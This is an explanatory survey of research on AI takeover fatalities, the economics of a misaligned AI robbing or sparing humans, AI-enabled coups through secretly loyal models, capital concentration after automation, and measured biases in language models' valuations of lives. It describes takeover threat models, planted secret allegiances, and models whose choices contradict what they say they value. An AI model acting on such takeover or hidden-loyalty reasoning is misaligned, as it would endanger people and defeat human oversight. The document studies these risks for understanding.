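Ryan Greenblatt quantifies these considerations in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He guesses that if misaligned AIs had seized effectively all power, about half of the people then alive would die on average, with a 25% chance of human extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. He counts as death some things that others might not, such as altering a person beyond recognition without their consent.

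The largest part of the estimate concerns industrial expansion, which would kill everyone unless the AI had some reason to prevent it. Greenblatt thinks it 85% likely that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive, whether from its own preferences or because someone else would compensate it. He gives perhaps a 20% chance that a slight motive isn't enough, for instance because the AI is in too much of a hurry, rival AIs are racing one another, or it never acts on such a minor goal. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives roughly a 70% chance that a slight motive exists and works. He then raises this figure a little, because the AI might care a good deal about people or might not want to expand quickly.

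| Cause of death | How many die | Chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| The AI wants to kill or transform people | 8% chance that many people die | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 25% of people on average | 5% |

Together these causes give about a 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die on average, so the expected share of people who die is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about 51%.

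The average would also be about half of humanity if takeovers killed everyone half the time and nobody the other half. Outcomes in the middle may well be rare, because people who saw the oceans heating up would fight, and an AI able to defeat them could probably kill everyone who was left. If so, most takeovers would leave either nearly everyone alive or nearly no one, and there would be less selection of who survives than the average suggests.

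A reader who shared many of Greenblatt's intuitions put the chance that the AI cares even slightly at no more than 10% to 15%. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with that figure makes extinction much more likely than not. His other numbers affect the result far less, so his estimate mostly reflects his position in the dispute over whether the AI would care slightly.

His discussion of the takeover bears on who would survive. A weaker AI would be more likely to kill large numbers of people, because it would find it harder to win otherwise. But it might kill fewer to keep human allies during the transition. That would favour people who cooperate with the AI, at least until it no longer needs them.

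### Whether people could be useful to it

A superintelligence might have some use for us. AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants* argues that even much weaker creatures can offer something worth trading for. Ants, for example, could clean inside pipes and crevices that people can't reach, and we would plausibly trade with them for that.

Economists have a more general argument, called comparative advantage, which Yudkowsky illustrates with two imaginary countries. Freedonia makes 10 hot dogs in 6 hours and 15 buns in 4. Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs in 25 hours, and Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs in 45 hours. They then swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, and each has what it wants. So trade benefits both countries even though Freedonia is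 better at making both goods.

The calculation assumes that the Sylvanians survive and keep their land. Freedonia might do better by removing them and building its own factories in Sylvania. Yudkowsky thinks something like this happened when Europeans reached the Americas, where they often gained more by taking the land than by trading with the people on it. Humans are unlikely to make more of what a superintelligence wants from Earth's sunlight than it could make from the same sunlight itself. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* adds that nobody has to pay people they can rob or force to work.

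### An AI that chooses between trade and theft

The economist Henry Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, accepts that the AI could rob people and asks how much it would steal. His hypothetical AI gives no weight to human welfare. Its goal is to make paperclips, which requires zinc that humans own. If a government can punish theft and doing so costs less than tolerating it, the AI buys the zinc. The cases in which no government can punish the AI are more interesting.

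Suppose first that several equally strong AIs each control a territory, and that people can move their production from one to another. The local AI can take everything at once and gain *S*. People will then leave for good, and it will get only a small amount, *s*, in every later period. Or it can take a moderate share, *T*, that is low enough for people to stay. Let *δ* (between 0 and 1) stand for its patience, meaning how much it values a gain in the next period compared with the same gain now. Taking the moderate share for ever is worth *T*/(1 − *δ*), and taking everything is worth *S* + *δs*/(1 − *δ*). The AI therefore holds back when

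*δ* ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*).

If *S* is 100, *T* is 60 and *s* is 20, the AI holds back when *δ* is at least 40/80, or 0.5. At exactly 0.5, both policies are worth 120. At these levels of power, the AI never buys the zinc, because taking a moderate share always gives it more.

If people have nowhere to go, the AI faces the same inequality for a different reason. Taking everything would leave people little reason to produce, so its later takings would fall. Thompson borrows this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a ruler with a secure hold on a country has an interest in its prosperity. A patient AI would tax people and might even commit to a fixed rate so that they would produce more. An impatient one would rob them in every period, whereas if they could leave, they could at least move somewhere that less would be taken from them.

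In the bleakest version, the AI gets only one chance to take anything. People produce only enough to live on, because the AI can't steal what they haven't made yet. A reasonably patient AI pays them in advance for the zinc it wants, and an impatient one ignores them. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires that people can't punish the AI, that they can't leave, and that the AI is impatient. He thinks a superintelligence would be patient, because it could back itself up and live indefinitely. He also warns that training AIs to care only about the near future, which some researchers propose as a safety measure, could make a powerful AI more predatory.

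Thompson assumes that the AI wants what people produce and has no better way to get it. He defends this with comparative advantage, because the AI's computing power may be worth more on other work, such as interstellar engineering. But his model doesn't let the AI replace people with machines. If the AI had that option, the patience that protects people in the model could lead it to get rid of them. Suppose that machines on the same land would yield 70 per period, instead of the 60 the AI gets in taxes, and would cost 500 to build. An AI with *δ* = 0.9 values the extra 10 per period at roughly 100, so it keeps the people. A more patient AI, with *δ* = 0.99, values it at roughly 1,000, so it builds the machines.

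Thompson briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from people. It would have little reason to rob them, but it could still destroy their environment as a side effect, and he suggests that humanity might pay it to stop. It's hard to see what people could pay with, since by assumption the AI doesn't want anything they make. The arguments about indifference and slight concern also apply to such an AI.

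Competition between AIs also looks less reassuring outside the model, because it would help the people the AIs compete for but endanger anyone who is just in the way. Thompson's rivals compete for human producers, who benefit from leaving one rival only if another would take less from them. Christiano, by contrast, considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A single ruler would lose almost nothing from a few days' delay, but one of several rivals could lose most of its share.

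If an AI spared people because they were useful, only useful people would be protected. Thompson hides this by treating humanity as a single player. The retired bus driver makes no zinc, and neither does a six-month-old. An AI that planned far ahead would still want the baby for what she might produce in 20 years, but it would have no such reason to feed the bus driver unless her family worked less hard without her. Thompson says that an AI which enslaved people would give them food, healthcare and education if that raised their output over the long run. That would give people some protection from pointless cruelty, but only until they could no longer work.

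### Bargains with other powers

Somebody else might reward the AI for sparing people. David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) proposes that if humanity ever builds an aligned superintelligence and settles much of the universe, some people should run many simulations of civilisations that are about to build AI. The simulators would give ten real planets to any misaligned AI that took over a simulation and left its people unharmed, and at most a server to run on to one that harmed them. A misaligned AI that took over our world could not be sure that it wasn't in such a simulation, so it would have a reason to spare people. It would have to commit itself to doing so before it became clever enough to find out whether it was in one.

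Suppose that by sparing humanity, the AI gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it is in a simulation of this kind, which has probability *p*. The expected gain from sparing humanity exceeds the expected loss when 10*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above about 9%.

Matolcsi would reduce the ten-planet reward in proportion to the number of people killed, but would still give the AI two planets for leaving some human population permanently alive and free. If the reduction is strictly proportional, an AI that kills 30% of people loses three planets, and one that kills 80% is left with two. The offer therefore encourages an AI to save everyone, but one that has already killed 80% of people in taking power would lose nothing by killing more, as long as it left some free population.

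Matolcsi quotes and answers several objections from Soares. The main one is that humanity's success or failure may already be almost settled, in which case hardly any successful humans would exist to reward the AI. If success depended on 75 coincidences, each with a 50% chance, the odds would be about one in 40 billion trillion, and the winners could barely secure one star for the losers by giving up everything they owned. The winners might also want to use their planets for other things. Matolcsi thinks the chances are much higher and that a small number of willing people could provide enough resources. The scheme might work, but only if a misaligned AI takes the possibility of being in a simulation seriously and correctly guesses what the simulators want.

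Aliens are another possible customer. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store people's brain states and sell them to aliens it met later. It could store everyone if each extra brain took almost no resources. A buyer who wanted living humans for a zoo would need only a sample. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* suggests that even a misaligned AI could keep humanity as a hedge, though a small population might be enough for that too.

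### Roko's basilisk

In one well-known thought experiment, a superintelligence punishes or spares people according to their past conduct. In 2010 a user called Roko suggested on the forum LessWrong that a future superintelligence might punish those who had known it was possible and had not helped to create it. Fear of punishment was supposed to make them help. People who had helped would be safe, and so would those who had never heard of the idea. Roko's AI was meant to be benevolent, and would punish a few people so that it could arrive sooner and save many more. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of it on the forum for several years. The idea became known as Roko's basilisk, after the legendary creature that kills anyone who looks at it.

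The basilisk is a weak reason to expect a superintelligence to spare people according to their past conduct. By the time the AI exists, people have already helped or not, and punishing them would use up resources without changing that. Defenders of the idea reply that an AI could benefit from being the sort of agent that carries out such threats, if people in the past could predict that it would. But those people would have to foresee the decisions of a mind that nobody has built, and they would have to give in. Someone who ignores such threats gives no future AI a reason to make them. Matolcsi leaves threats out of his own scheme partly because he suspects that a smart AI wouldn't yield to them, and people can refuse to yield too.

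### Who would be spared

Writers on misaligned AI say little about which humans it would spare. Christiano and Soares debate whether people would survive, Greenblatt estimates how many would die, and Thompson treats humanity as a single actor. None of them asks whether age or country would affect who survived.

This possibility comes up only in a few scattered remarks. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous essayist, argues that bunkers and private armies would not save billionaires, because an AI bent on extinction would not respect wealth. The open letter *An appeal to AI superintelligence* gives future AIs reasons to preserve humanity, and invites readers to spread copies, hoping to influence what those AIs learn from. One reader added that he didn't want to die. A reply under the same title accepts some of the letter's arguments as reasons to keep some humans, but nowhere near the present number.

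More detailed answers would probably have to start from how an AI gets its preferences. Greenblatt notes that a misaligned AI could come to care about humans in particular, in ways that are good or bad for them, because they are so prominent in its training. By the same reasoning, it could care more about some kinds of people than others, and its builders might not know which.

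## An automated economy whose owners no longer need other people's work

Even an obedient AI could lead to selection by making most people's work unnecessary. Governments pay for clinics partly because healthy people work, pay taxes and serve in the army. If machines did all of that, the clinics would only be an expense, and a government short of money might close them without wishing anyone harm.

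### Why rulers share

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues, gives a general account of why selfish leaders spend money on other people, called selectorate theory. The selectorate is everyone with some say in who leads. The winning coalition is the part of it whose support a leader needs to stay in office, perhaps a few dozen generals and relatives in a dictatorship, or millions of voters in a democracy. Leaders reward the coalition because they lose office without its support.

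Suppose a leader has $1 billion to spend in a country of a million adults. If he needs 100 supporters, he can give each of them $10 million, which is more than clinics or clean water would be worth to them. If he needs 500,000, the same money comes to $2,000 each. Clinics and clean water that cost $1 billion and are worth $3,000 to each person would please his supporters more, so he builds them, and the other half of the country gets them too.

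Supporters also consider how they would do under a rival. A rival who needs only 100 people can pick them from the whole selectorate of about a million, so a supporter who changes sides has roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of a lasting place in the new coalition. When the coalition is half the selectorate, the chance is one in two. A leader who relies on a small coalition from a large selectorate can therefore pay less for its loyalty and keep more of the money.

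*The Intelligence Curse* (Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, 2025) makes a similar argument about an economy in which AI does the work. It draws on selectorate theory only indirectly, through a study of oil states by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Drago and Laine argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits, and because they can threaten the powerful by voting or revolting. For example, a state that wants more revenue builds schools and reliable courts, and a technology company that wants good engineers pays them well and even does their laundry.

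AI would weaken the first reason directly. Drago and Laine expect large companies to stop hiring juniors first, then replace managers and, in a few cases, the chief executive. Once employers no longer need workers, nobody earns a return by educating people or keeping them healthy. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse. They accept the common objection that parents may well always want human teachers, but argue that the state would have no economic reason to fund the schools.

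Automation would not by itself shrink a democratic leader's coalition, since the leader would still need votes. The argument therefore depends on whether votes would still constrain leaders once voters could no longer strike or withhold taxes. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), doubts that they would, because he thinks democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the population. Rich democracies spend a great deal on pensioners who do no paid work, and politicians fear their votes, which is some evidence against his view. But these pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day, so their pensions don't show what would happen if nobody worked.

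### The evidence from oil states

Some governments already get their income largely from sources other than their people's work, and the results vary widely. Norway's oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per Norwegian. The Democratic Republic of Congo has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals, but nearly three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that the two countries differ in too many other ways for the comparison to show much, which seems fair.

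Oman and Equatorial Guinea are better matched, since each had a little over $8,000 per person in resource income between 1995 and 2014 and had been ruled by one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, 159 of every thousand children born died young in 1971, compared with 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's small circle kept the oil wealth, the number fell from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog say rulers like Oman's were generous because they faced credible threats of revolt, which made it safer to buy people off with public services.

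So rulers who don't need people's work may still look after them for fear of a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this would protect anyone from a ruler with advanced AI, who could detect one early and put it down with drones. He could also withdraw the services once the danger had passed.

Their better hope is good institutions. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2006), in *Cursed by Resources or Institutions?*, found that natural resources raise national income where institutions favour producers and lower it where institutions favour people who grab wealth. Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil. Smith and Waldner (2021), in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, report substantial evidence that resource wealth doesn't damage a country's politics at all. They trace the disagreement among scholars partly to measurement error.

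This record is evidence against the claim that an automated economy would turn every democracy into a dictatorship like Equatorial Guinea. But AI could put more strain on institutions than oil does. Oil states still need some people to run the army and the ministries, and AI could do those jobs too. A government that expects its oil to run out also has a reason to develop other industries, which it wouldn't have with AI because AI wouldn't run out.

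### Three routes to a coup

A ruler who can do without workers may still need soldiers and officials, and they can refuse orders. The number of soldiers a ruler needs has depended on the weapons available. Drago and Laine take an example from *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), a study of how technology limits the kinds of state that survive. Bronze was so scarce that it could equip only a small elite in chariots, who then dominated everyone else. Iron was common enough to equip whole armies, and as power spread, economic inequality fell. Automated weapons could reverse this by letting one person command an army alone.

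Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three routes to such a takeover in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). In the first, a head of government replaces human staff with AI systems personally loyal to him. An order to arrest the opposition normally passes through many people, any of whom might leak it or refuse. AI soldiers and clerks that served only the leader would carry it out.

The second route is a secret loyalty, in which someone at an AI company trains a hidden allegiance into a model, and governments and armies then adopt it, believing it serves them. If the model helps build its successors, it could pass the allegiance on to them, so the conspirators might wait years before using it.

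On the third route, a small group has sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking and designing weapons. The group can beat the systems that others use, so it doesn't need to corrupt them. Outsiders therefore have a reason to care about the 2026 dispute over access to top models.

The safeguards would have to differ too. AI systems would have to refuse unlawful orders from anyone to keep a president from using them as a loyal army. Independent inspectors would have to examine how companies train their models to find secret loyalties, and several institutions would need AI of similar strength to prevent exclusive access. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), wants autonomous weapons to answer to courts, legislatures and senior human overseers. He worries that a drone army would obey illegal commands that trained soldiers might resist.

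Drago and Laine are unsure whether AI would make coups easier overall. AI would let fewer people control an army, but software could also enforce limits that now depend on social norms. An army whose weapons refused illegal orders might well be safer than one of frightened conscripts. But anyone who could change the software could make the weapons obey those orders. After a successful coup, the winning coalition might consist of the handful of people with that access, who would not need to pay the machines under them.

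### When wages no longer matter

A few people could also end up with nearly everything by legal means. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel (2025) start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past because tools and factories needed workers, so as the rich accumulated more of this capital, its return fell and wages rose. Robots that could work without people would remove this limit on returns, and wealth could then concentrate as Piketty described.

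How easily capital can replace labour is called the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. In the standard model, if technology and the number of workers stay fixed while the amount of capital, *K*, grows, then

capital income ÷ wages is proportional to *K*^(1 − 1/*σ*).

Suppose capital earns 40% of income and workers earn 60%, and then the amount of capital quadruples. If *σ* is 0.5, the ratio of capital income to labour income falls to a quarter of what it was, and capital's share drops to about 14%. If *σ* is 2, the ratio doubles, and capital's share rises to about 57%. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates which found that capital has not been a close substitute for labour, at least in the United States, but they expect advanced AI to change that.

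Suppose that ten people live in this economy and two of them own all the capital. Everyone works and earns 6, and each owner gets another 20 from capital. Automation then raises output from 100 to 1,000, of which 20 goes to wages and 980 to capital. The table also includes the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same income and approaches 1 when one person has it all.

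| | Income of each non-owner | Income of each owner | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 6 | 26 | 0.32 |
| After automation | 2 | 492 | 0.78 |
| After automation, with a 10% public stake in capital | 11.8 | 452.8 | 0.71 |

The economy is ten times as productive, but without a public stake, eight of the ten people are poorer. A 10% stake pays 98 in total, or 9.8 each, which leaves non-owners with nearly twice what they had before automation. A stake of about 4% would bring them back to 6. Inequality would still be extreme even with the 10% stake. The highest Gini coefficient on record for a country's income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014, and Trammell and Patel think full automation could push it to 0.95 or beyond.

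Wages in this example fall in absolute terms as well as relative to other income, which takes a stronger assumption than a rising capital share. In the earlier calculation with *σ* = 2, quadrupling capital raises output to 196 and everyone's wage from 6 to 8.4, even though workers get a smaller share. For wages to drop to 2, machines would have to do the same work for less, or people and machines would both have to need something scarce, such as land, whose owners took a growing share of income. Matthew Barnett, whom Drago and Laine quote, guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence before 2045, and a two in three chance before 2125.

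The two owners in the example were already owners when automation arrived, and Trammell and Patel expect the same in the real economy. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth, and 42% owned no stocks in 2022. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, but an ordinary house in Kansas City doesn't help build robots. The fastest-growing companies may also stay private, where only large investors can buy in. Private firms' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

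Whole countries could be left behind in the same way. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because imported machines and methods made their underused workers much more productive. If production no longer needed workers, the economic gaps between most countries would stay about as large as the initial gaps in their capital. Emigration might not help. Drago and Laine expect rich countries to admit fewer people once immigrants add little to the economy, and they fear something like a global caste system based on country of birth.

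### The economists' replies

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI could greatly increase capital's share of income but denies that the share must approach 100%. He argues that this would happen only if people had no comparative advantage in any task, or if capital kept outgrowing labour forever. As the capital stock grows, more of it has to be replaced each year, until replacement uses up all new investment. Fast progress speeds up depreciation, because next year's AI makes this year's chips obsolete. Investors also want perhaps 3–5% a year for waiting to spend their money. If returns eventually fall too low to cover both depreciation and what investors want for waiting, capital stops growing and its share might settle at 60% or 70%.

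With output at 1,000 and capital's share at 70%, wages would total 300, or 30 for each of the ten people, five times what they were before automation. Nobody would need a public stake to stay out of poverty. But the two owners would still have 380 each, and probably far more political influence than anyone else.

Trammell and Patel think that only a steeply progressive global tax on capital could prevent extreme inequality. Albrecht also objects that as long as workers still matter, such a tax would hurt them. Savers would invest less, so workers would have fewer machines and earn less. This objection is strong before automation, when 10% of capital income would pay each of the ten people only 0.4, and a 7% fall in wages would cancel that out. It is much weaker after full automation. Even if the tax halved capital income and destroyed all wages, a 10% share would pay each person 4.9, compared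 with the 2 they would otherwise earn.

The economic case for the tax therefore gets stronger as people's work loses its value, but people also have less power to demand it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly suggests that agreements to share power may be possible only before AI transforms the economy. One way round this would be to pass the law early and have it take effect only when capital's share of income crosses some threshold.

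### Promises, funds and taxes

The windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, has this kind of structure. It turns the promise that Bostrom wanted from AI companies into a binding commitment that applies once a company's profits pass a threshold, such as 1% of world output. Inequality could grow a great deal before any company reached a threshold that high. World output is over $100 trillion a year, so 1% is more than $1 trillion. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei imagines AI, chip and software companies with about $3 trillion in yearly revenue and individual fortunes well into the trillions. If he means their combined revenue, there might be no single company with enough profit to owe anything. Companies can also abandon such promises. OpenAI originally limited the profits its investors could take, so that the rest would go to the world if AI came to make up most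 of the economy. Drago and Laine point out that by April 2025 it was already changing its structure to remove the limit.

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a different remedy, a public wealth fund that would own investments on the public's behalf, as Norway's does. The fund's income would grow with the value of its investments and wouldn't depend on one company making a record profit. But a fund limited to shares on the stock market would miss the private companies that Trammell and Patel expect to grow fastest. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), which accompanied Amodei's essay of the same name, raises this problem with existing American capital accounts for individuals. These accounts can hold only index funds, and Anthropic wants them to be able to hold stakes in AI companies.

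The Decoder reported that the capital accounts would start at birth. Anthropic's other proposals depend on the unemployment rate. At around 5%, it recommends training grants, incentives for firms to keep their staff, and wage insurance, which partly compensates people who have to take a worse-paid job. At around 10%, it prioritises more generous unemployment insurance. If unemployment reached unprecedented levels, the government would have to replace the incomes of a large share of workers, perhaps through a basic income, a sovereign wealth fund or equity stakes in companies. Amodei suggests funding a basic income by taxing the relevant companies or raising capital gains tax.

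Unemployment could be a poor trigger for the larger measures, however. In the ten-person economy everyone still has a job after automation, so the unemployment rate is zero even though wages have fallen by two-thirds. Anthropic recognises the problem and says that governments should also watch wages and labour's share of national income. The threshold for the larger measures should probably depend on those figures too.

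Amodei had also suggested in January that rich companies might go on paying employees long after their work had stopped adding value, and said that Anthropic was considering ways to do this for its own staff. He and his co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. These steps could help many people, but the givers would still choose whom to help. A continued salary would protect Anthropic's employees when AI took over their work, but it would not protect bus drivers who lost their jobs to AI.

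A tax or a public fund covers more people, though usually only within one country. If four of the eight non-owners in the example lived abroad, a national fund might leave them with 2 each while the four at home got more than 11.8 each. Drago and Laine also expect competition between states to discourage redistribution, because a country that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone an income could fall behind one that didn't. They add that large reductions in inequality have historically come from war, revolution, state collapse and plague, and hardly ever from deliberate political decisions. Trammell and Patel want a global tax partly to deal with this competition, but it would need governments to cooperate far more closely than they do now.

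Higher incomes would not guarantee non-owners a say in decisions. A non-owner with 11.8 would have more options than before automation, but the owners would still control 90% of the capital, and parliament could cut her payment the next year. Many readers of Laine's essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, from which part of *The Intelligence Curse* grew, thought he was worried mainly about inequality between people. He added a note explaining that he was more concerned that society would have less reason to care about humans and that existing powers would become harder to displace. A personal account that the law treats as private property would offer more protection than a yearly payment, because taking it away would be confiscation. Voting shares would go further by giving people some control over what the companies do.

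Drago and Laine would rather keep people economically useful by developing technology that makes them more productive and spreads control of AI more widely. If that worked, people would keep the bargaining power that a basic income can't replace. But this approach goes against the incentives they describe, because an employer who can get the same work from a cheaper machine has no reason to hire a person.

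### Amodei's suggestion that AI systems might reward people

In all of these remedies, people or their governments decide who gets what. Near the end of *Machines of Loving Grace* in 2024, Amodei mentioned a stranger possibility, a capitalist economy of AI systems that would give resources to humans according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans". Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, later rejected this idea.

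The sentence is one of several guesses about a distant problem, though on its own it sounds like a plan to have machines grade people and pay them accordingly. Amodei had just argued that comparative advantage would keep people employed for a while, but that AI would eventually become so capable and cheap that the present economy would no longer make sense. He thought a large basic income might be a small part of the answer. He also mentioned an economy based on reputation points, as in a novel by Cory Doctorow, and the chance that people would remain economically valuable. He said that the AI systems' judgement should ultimately derive from human values, that all these ideas had many possible problems, and that people would have to prevent exploitative versions.

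So he was not recommending the arrangement. Everybody could be rich under it, because the AI systems would have vast amounts to distribute. They might pay a woman for looking after her father, or a man for persisting with the cello even though he plays badly. Markets pay little or nothing for either, but many people would think they deserve reward more than some of the things markets do pay for.

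Someone the systems don't think worth rewarding might have nowhere else to go. An employer's low opinion of a worker matters less when others are hiring, and Amodei did write of many AI systems, not one. But if the systems had similar training, they might all reach the same verdict. People would also learn what the systems rewarded. The bus driver might drop her column attacking the AI, even if nobody had ever lost money for writing one, because she couldn't be sure it wouldn't count against her. That would be domination in Pettit's sense, and if the rewards gradually changed what she wanted to write, she could lose some of her autonomy too.

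An appeal to "human values" wouldn't settle whom the systems should reward, because people disagree about merit. Some would pay a monk for a life of prayer, while others would think he had wasted his life. An equal dividend avoids the question, since each of the ten people gets 9.8 from a public stake regardless of how anyone judges the way they live. A society could also guarantee everyone a comfortable income and let AI systems add rewards on top. If the systems had no power over the guarantee, the bus driver could lose a bonus by insulting them but would keep her guaranteed income.

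In 2026 Amodei put taxes and income support first, but he described them as ways to buy time. He still hoped that AI would eventually help restructure markets to work for everyone. The AI's suggestions would be ordinary advice only if people could reject or reverse them; otherwise the AI would be deciding who got what, even if it never graded anyone.

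## How current language models weigh different people's lives

An AI that gave people what it thought they deserved would need a way to rank them. Researchers can already get rankings of people from language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by asking certain kinds of questions. Even if a model's answer denies that it values one country's people above another's, thousands of its other answers may together imply that it does.

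### From forced choices to an exchange rate

The best-known measurements come from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which covered 23 models. The researchers described two possible states of the world, A and B, and asked the model to reply with only the letter of the one it would prefer. Some outcomes were trivial, such as receiving a kayak, and others concerned lives, such as a certain number of Nigerians surviving a terminal illness. The researchers usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options because some models tend to pick whichever comes first.

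They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²)],

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If two outcomes have mean utilities of 1 and 0.5, and each has a variance of 0.125, the expression in brackets is 0.5/0.5 = 1, and the language model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time. In practice the calculation runs the other way. A computer starts from the choices and looks for the means and variances that best reproduce them.

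The answers of large models fit a single scale of this kind well, whereas random answers would not. In the largest models, the chance of a circular preference (preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*) was below 1%.

The last step relates utility to the number of people. For each group, the researchers fitted the curve

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*,

where *N* is the number of people and *a* and *b* are constants for that group. Suppose *a* is 1 for both Japanese and Americans, while *b* is 2.3 for Japanese and 0 for Americans. Saving one Japanese person then has a utility of 2.3, because ln 1 = 0. Saving ten Americans has the same utility, because ln 10 is about 2.3. The exchange rate is ten American lives to one Japanese life, which is roughly what Mazeika and colleagues found for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

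The exchange rate depends on how strongly a model prefers saving more people, as well as how strongly it prefers one group to another. If *a* were 0.5 for both countries and the gap in *b* stayed at 2.3, it would take about 100 Americans to match one Japanese person. A modest preference between groups can therefore produce a very large exchange rate if the model only slightly prefers saving a hundred people to saving ten.

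GPT-4o's answers also ranked Pakistani lives above Chinese ones and Chinese lives above American ones. They implied that about ten Christian lives were worth one atheist's, and that the model's own wellbeing mattered more than a middle-class American's. That last result may partly reflect confusion about who "you" referred to in the questions. A reader who tested the smaller GPT-4o mini found that its answers put much less value on benefits to "you" when the question defined "you" as an AI assistant.

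### Did the gaps shrink in newer models?

For *LLM Exchange Rates Updated* (October 2025), the pseudonymous blogger arctotherium ran the exchange-rate experiment on newer models. The gaps between countries had shrunk in several of these models, but not all.

| Model | How it valued lives by country |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (original study) | One Nigerian equals about 20 Americans |
| GPT-5 | Almost equal |
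| GPT-5 Nano | One Pakistani equals almost 50 Britons or Americans |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Nigerians highest, Americans and Europeans much lower |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Nigerians highest, a third above the French, who are lowest |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Small gaps, Americans highest |
| Kimi K2 | One Nigerian equals fewer than two Americans |

The rows aren't fully comparable because the GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano results come from questions about people dying, while arctotherium mostly asked the other models about saving people from terminal illness. Mazeika has described the GPT-4o figure as coming from a terminal-illness experiment, though the blogger believed it came from questions about deaths. Part of the apparent improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 may therefore come from the change of question. GPT-5 Nano, a small and less coherent model, seemed to prefer more Chinese deaths to fewer, but this may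 well be noise.

Race and sex produced more consistent gaps. GPT-5 treated all nonwhite groups almost equally but valued saving a white person a twentieth as much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued a white life at an eighth of a black one. Nearly every model valued women above men, by about 1.5 to 1 in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 12 to 1 in GPT-5 Nano. Grok 4 Fast, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was the exception and came close to equality on both race and sex. When arctotherium asked Gemini 2.5 Flash about years of healthy life instead of terminal illness, the racial gap was far smaller, and the model valued white people about half as much as others.

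The immigration results suggest that the models were reacting to wording at least as much as to the people described. The blogger included both "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens", two labels for much the same group. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" above every other category, including native-born Americans, but ranked "illegal aliens" below every category except US immigration officers. GPT-5 valued an "undocumented immigrant" roughly ten times as highly as an "illegal alien". If an AI used such valuations to decide whom to rescue, a person's chances would depend on which label was used to describe them.

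The pattern persisted in 2026. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. Utilities fitted to some of a model's choices predicted its remaining choices with 94% accuracy on average. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about an experiment with the same design, reports that models rated people from sub-Saharan Africa far above western Europeans, and atheists and Muslims far above Christians. These preferences have the same direction as GPT-4o's, although some models from late 2025 had come close to treating countries equally.

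### Ties, wording and the task at hand

A person who thinks all lives are equal can't say so when the only permitted answers are A and B. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested this on GPT-4o with two rating scales. GPT-4o consistently rated lives from different countries as equal when the scale had a neutral midpoint, but its ratings showed a hierarchy when the scale had none. Many models seem to give a neutral answer when one is allowed. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), which allowed answers such as "equal preference" and "depends", 24 models gave them between 48% and 100% of the time when asked to state their preferences.

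Mazeika and colleagues argue that their method already allows for indifference. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to pick option A whichever outcome A stood for, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick B. Averaging over both orders turns such habits into a 50–50 split, and the fitted utilities then predict a model's other choices much better. This is a good answer to the complaint that order drives the results, but a less convincing one to the objection about the neutral midpoint, because a truly indifferent model should not produce a hierarchy when the midpoint is removed. GPT-4o seems to treat people as equal when it can, but to favour the same ones when it has to choose. If an AI like that had only one dose of a cure to give, this tendency would decide who lived, unless the AI could choose at random.

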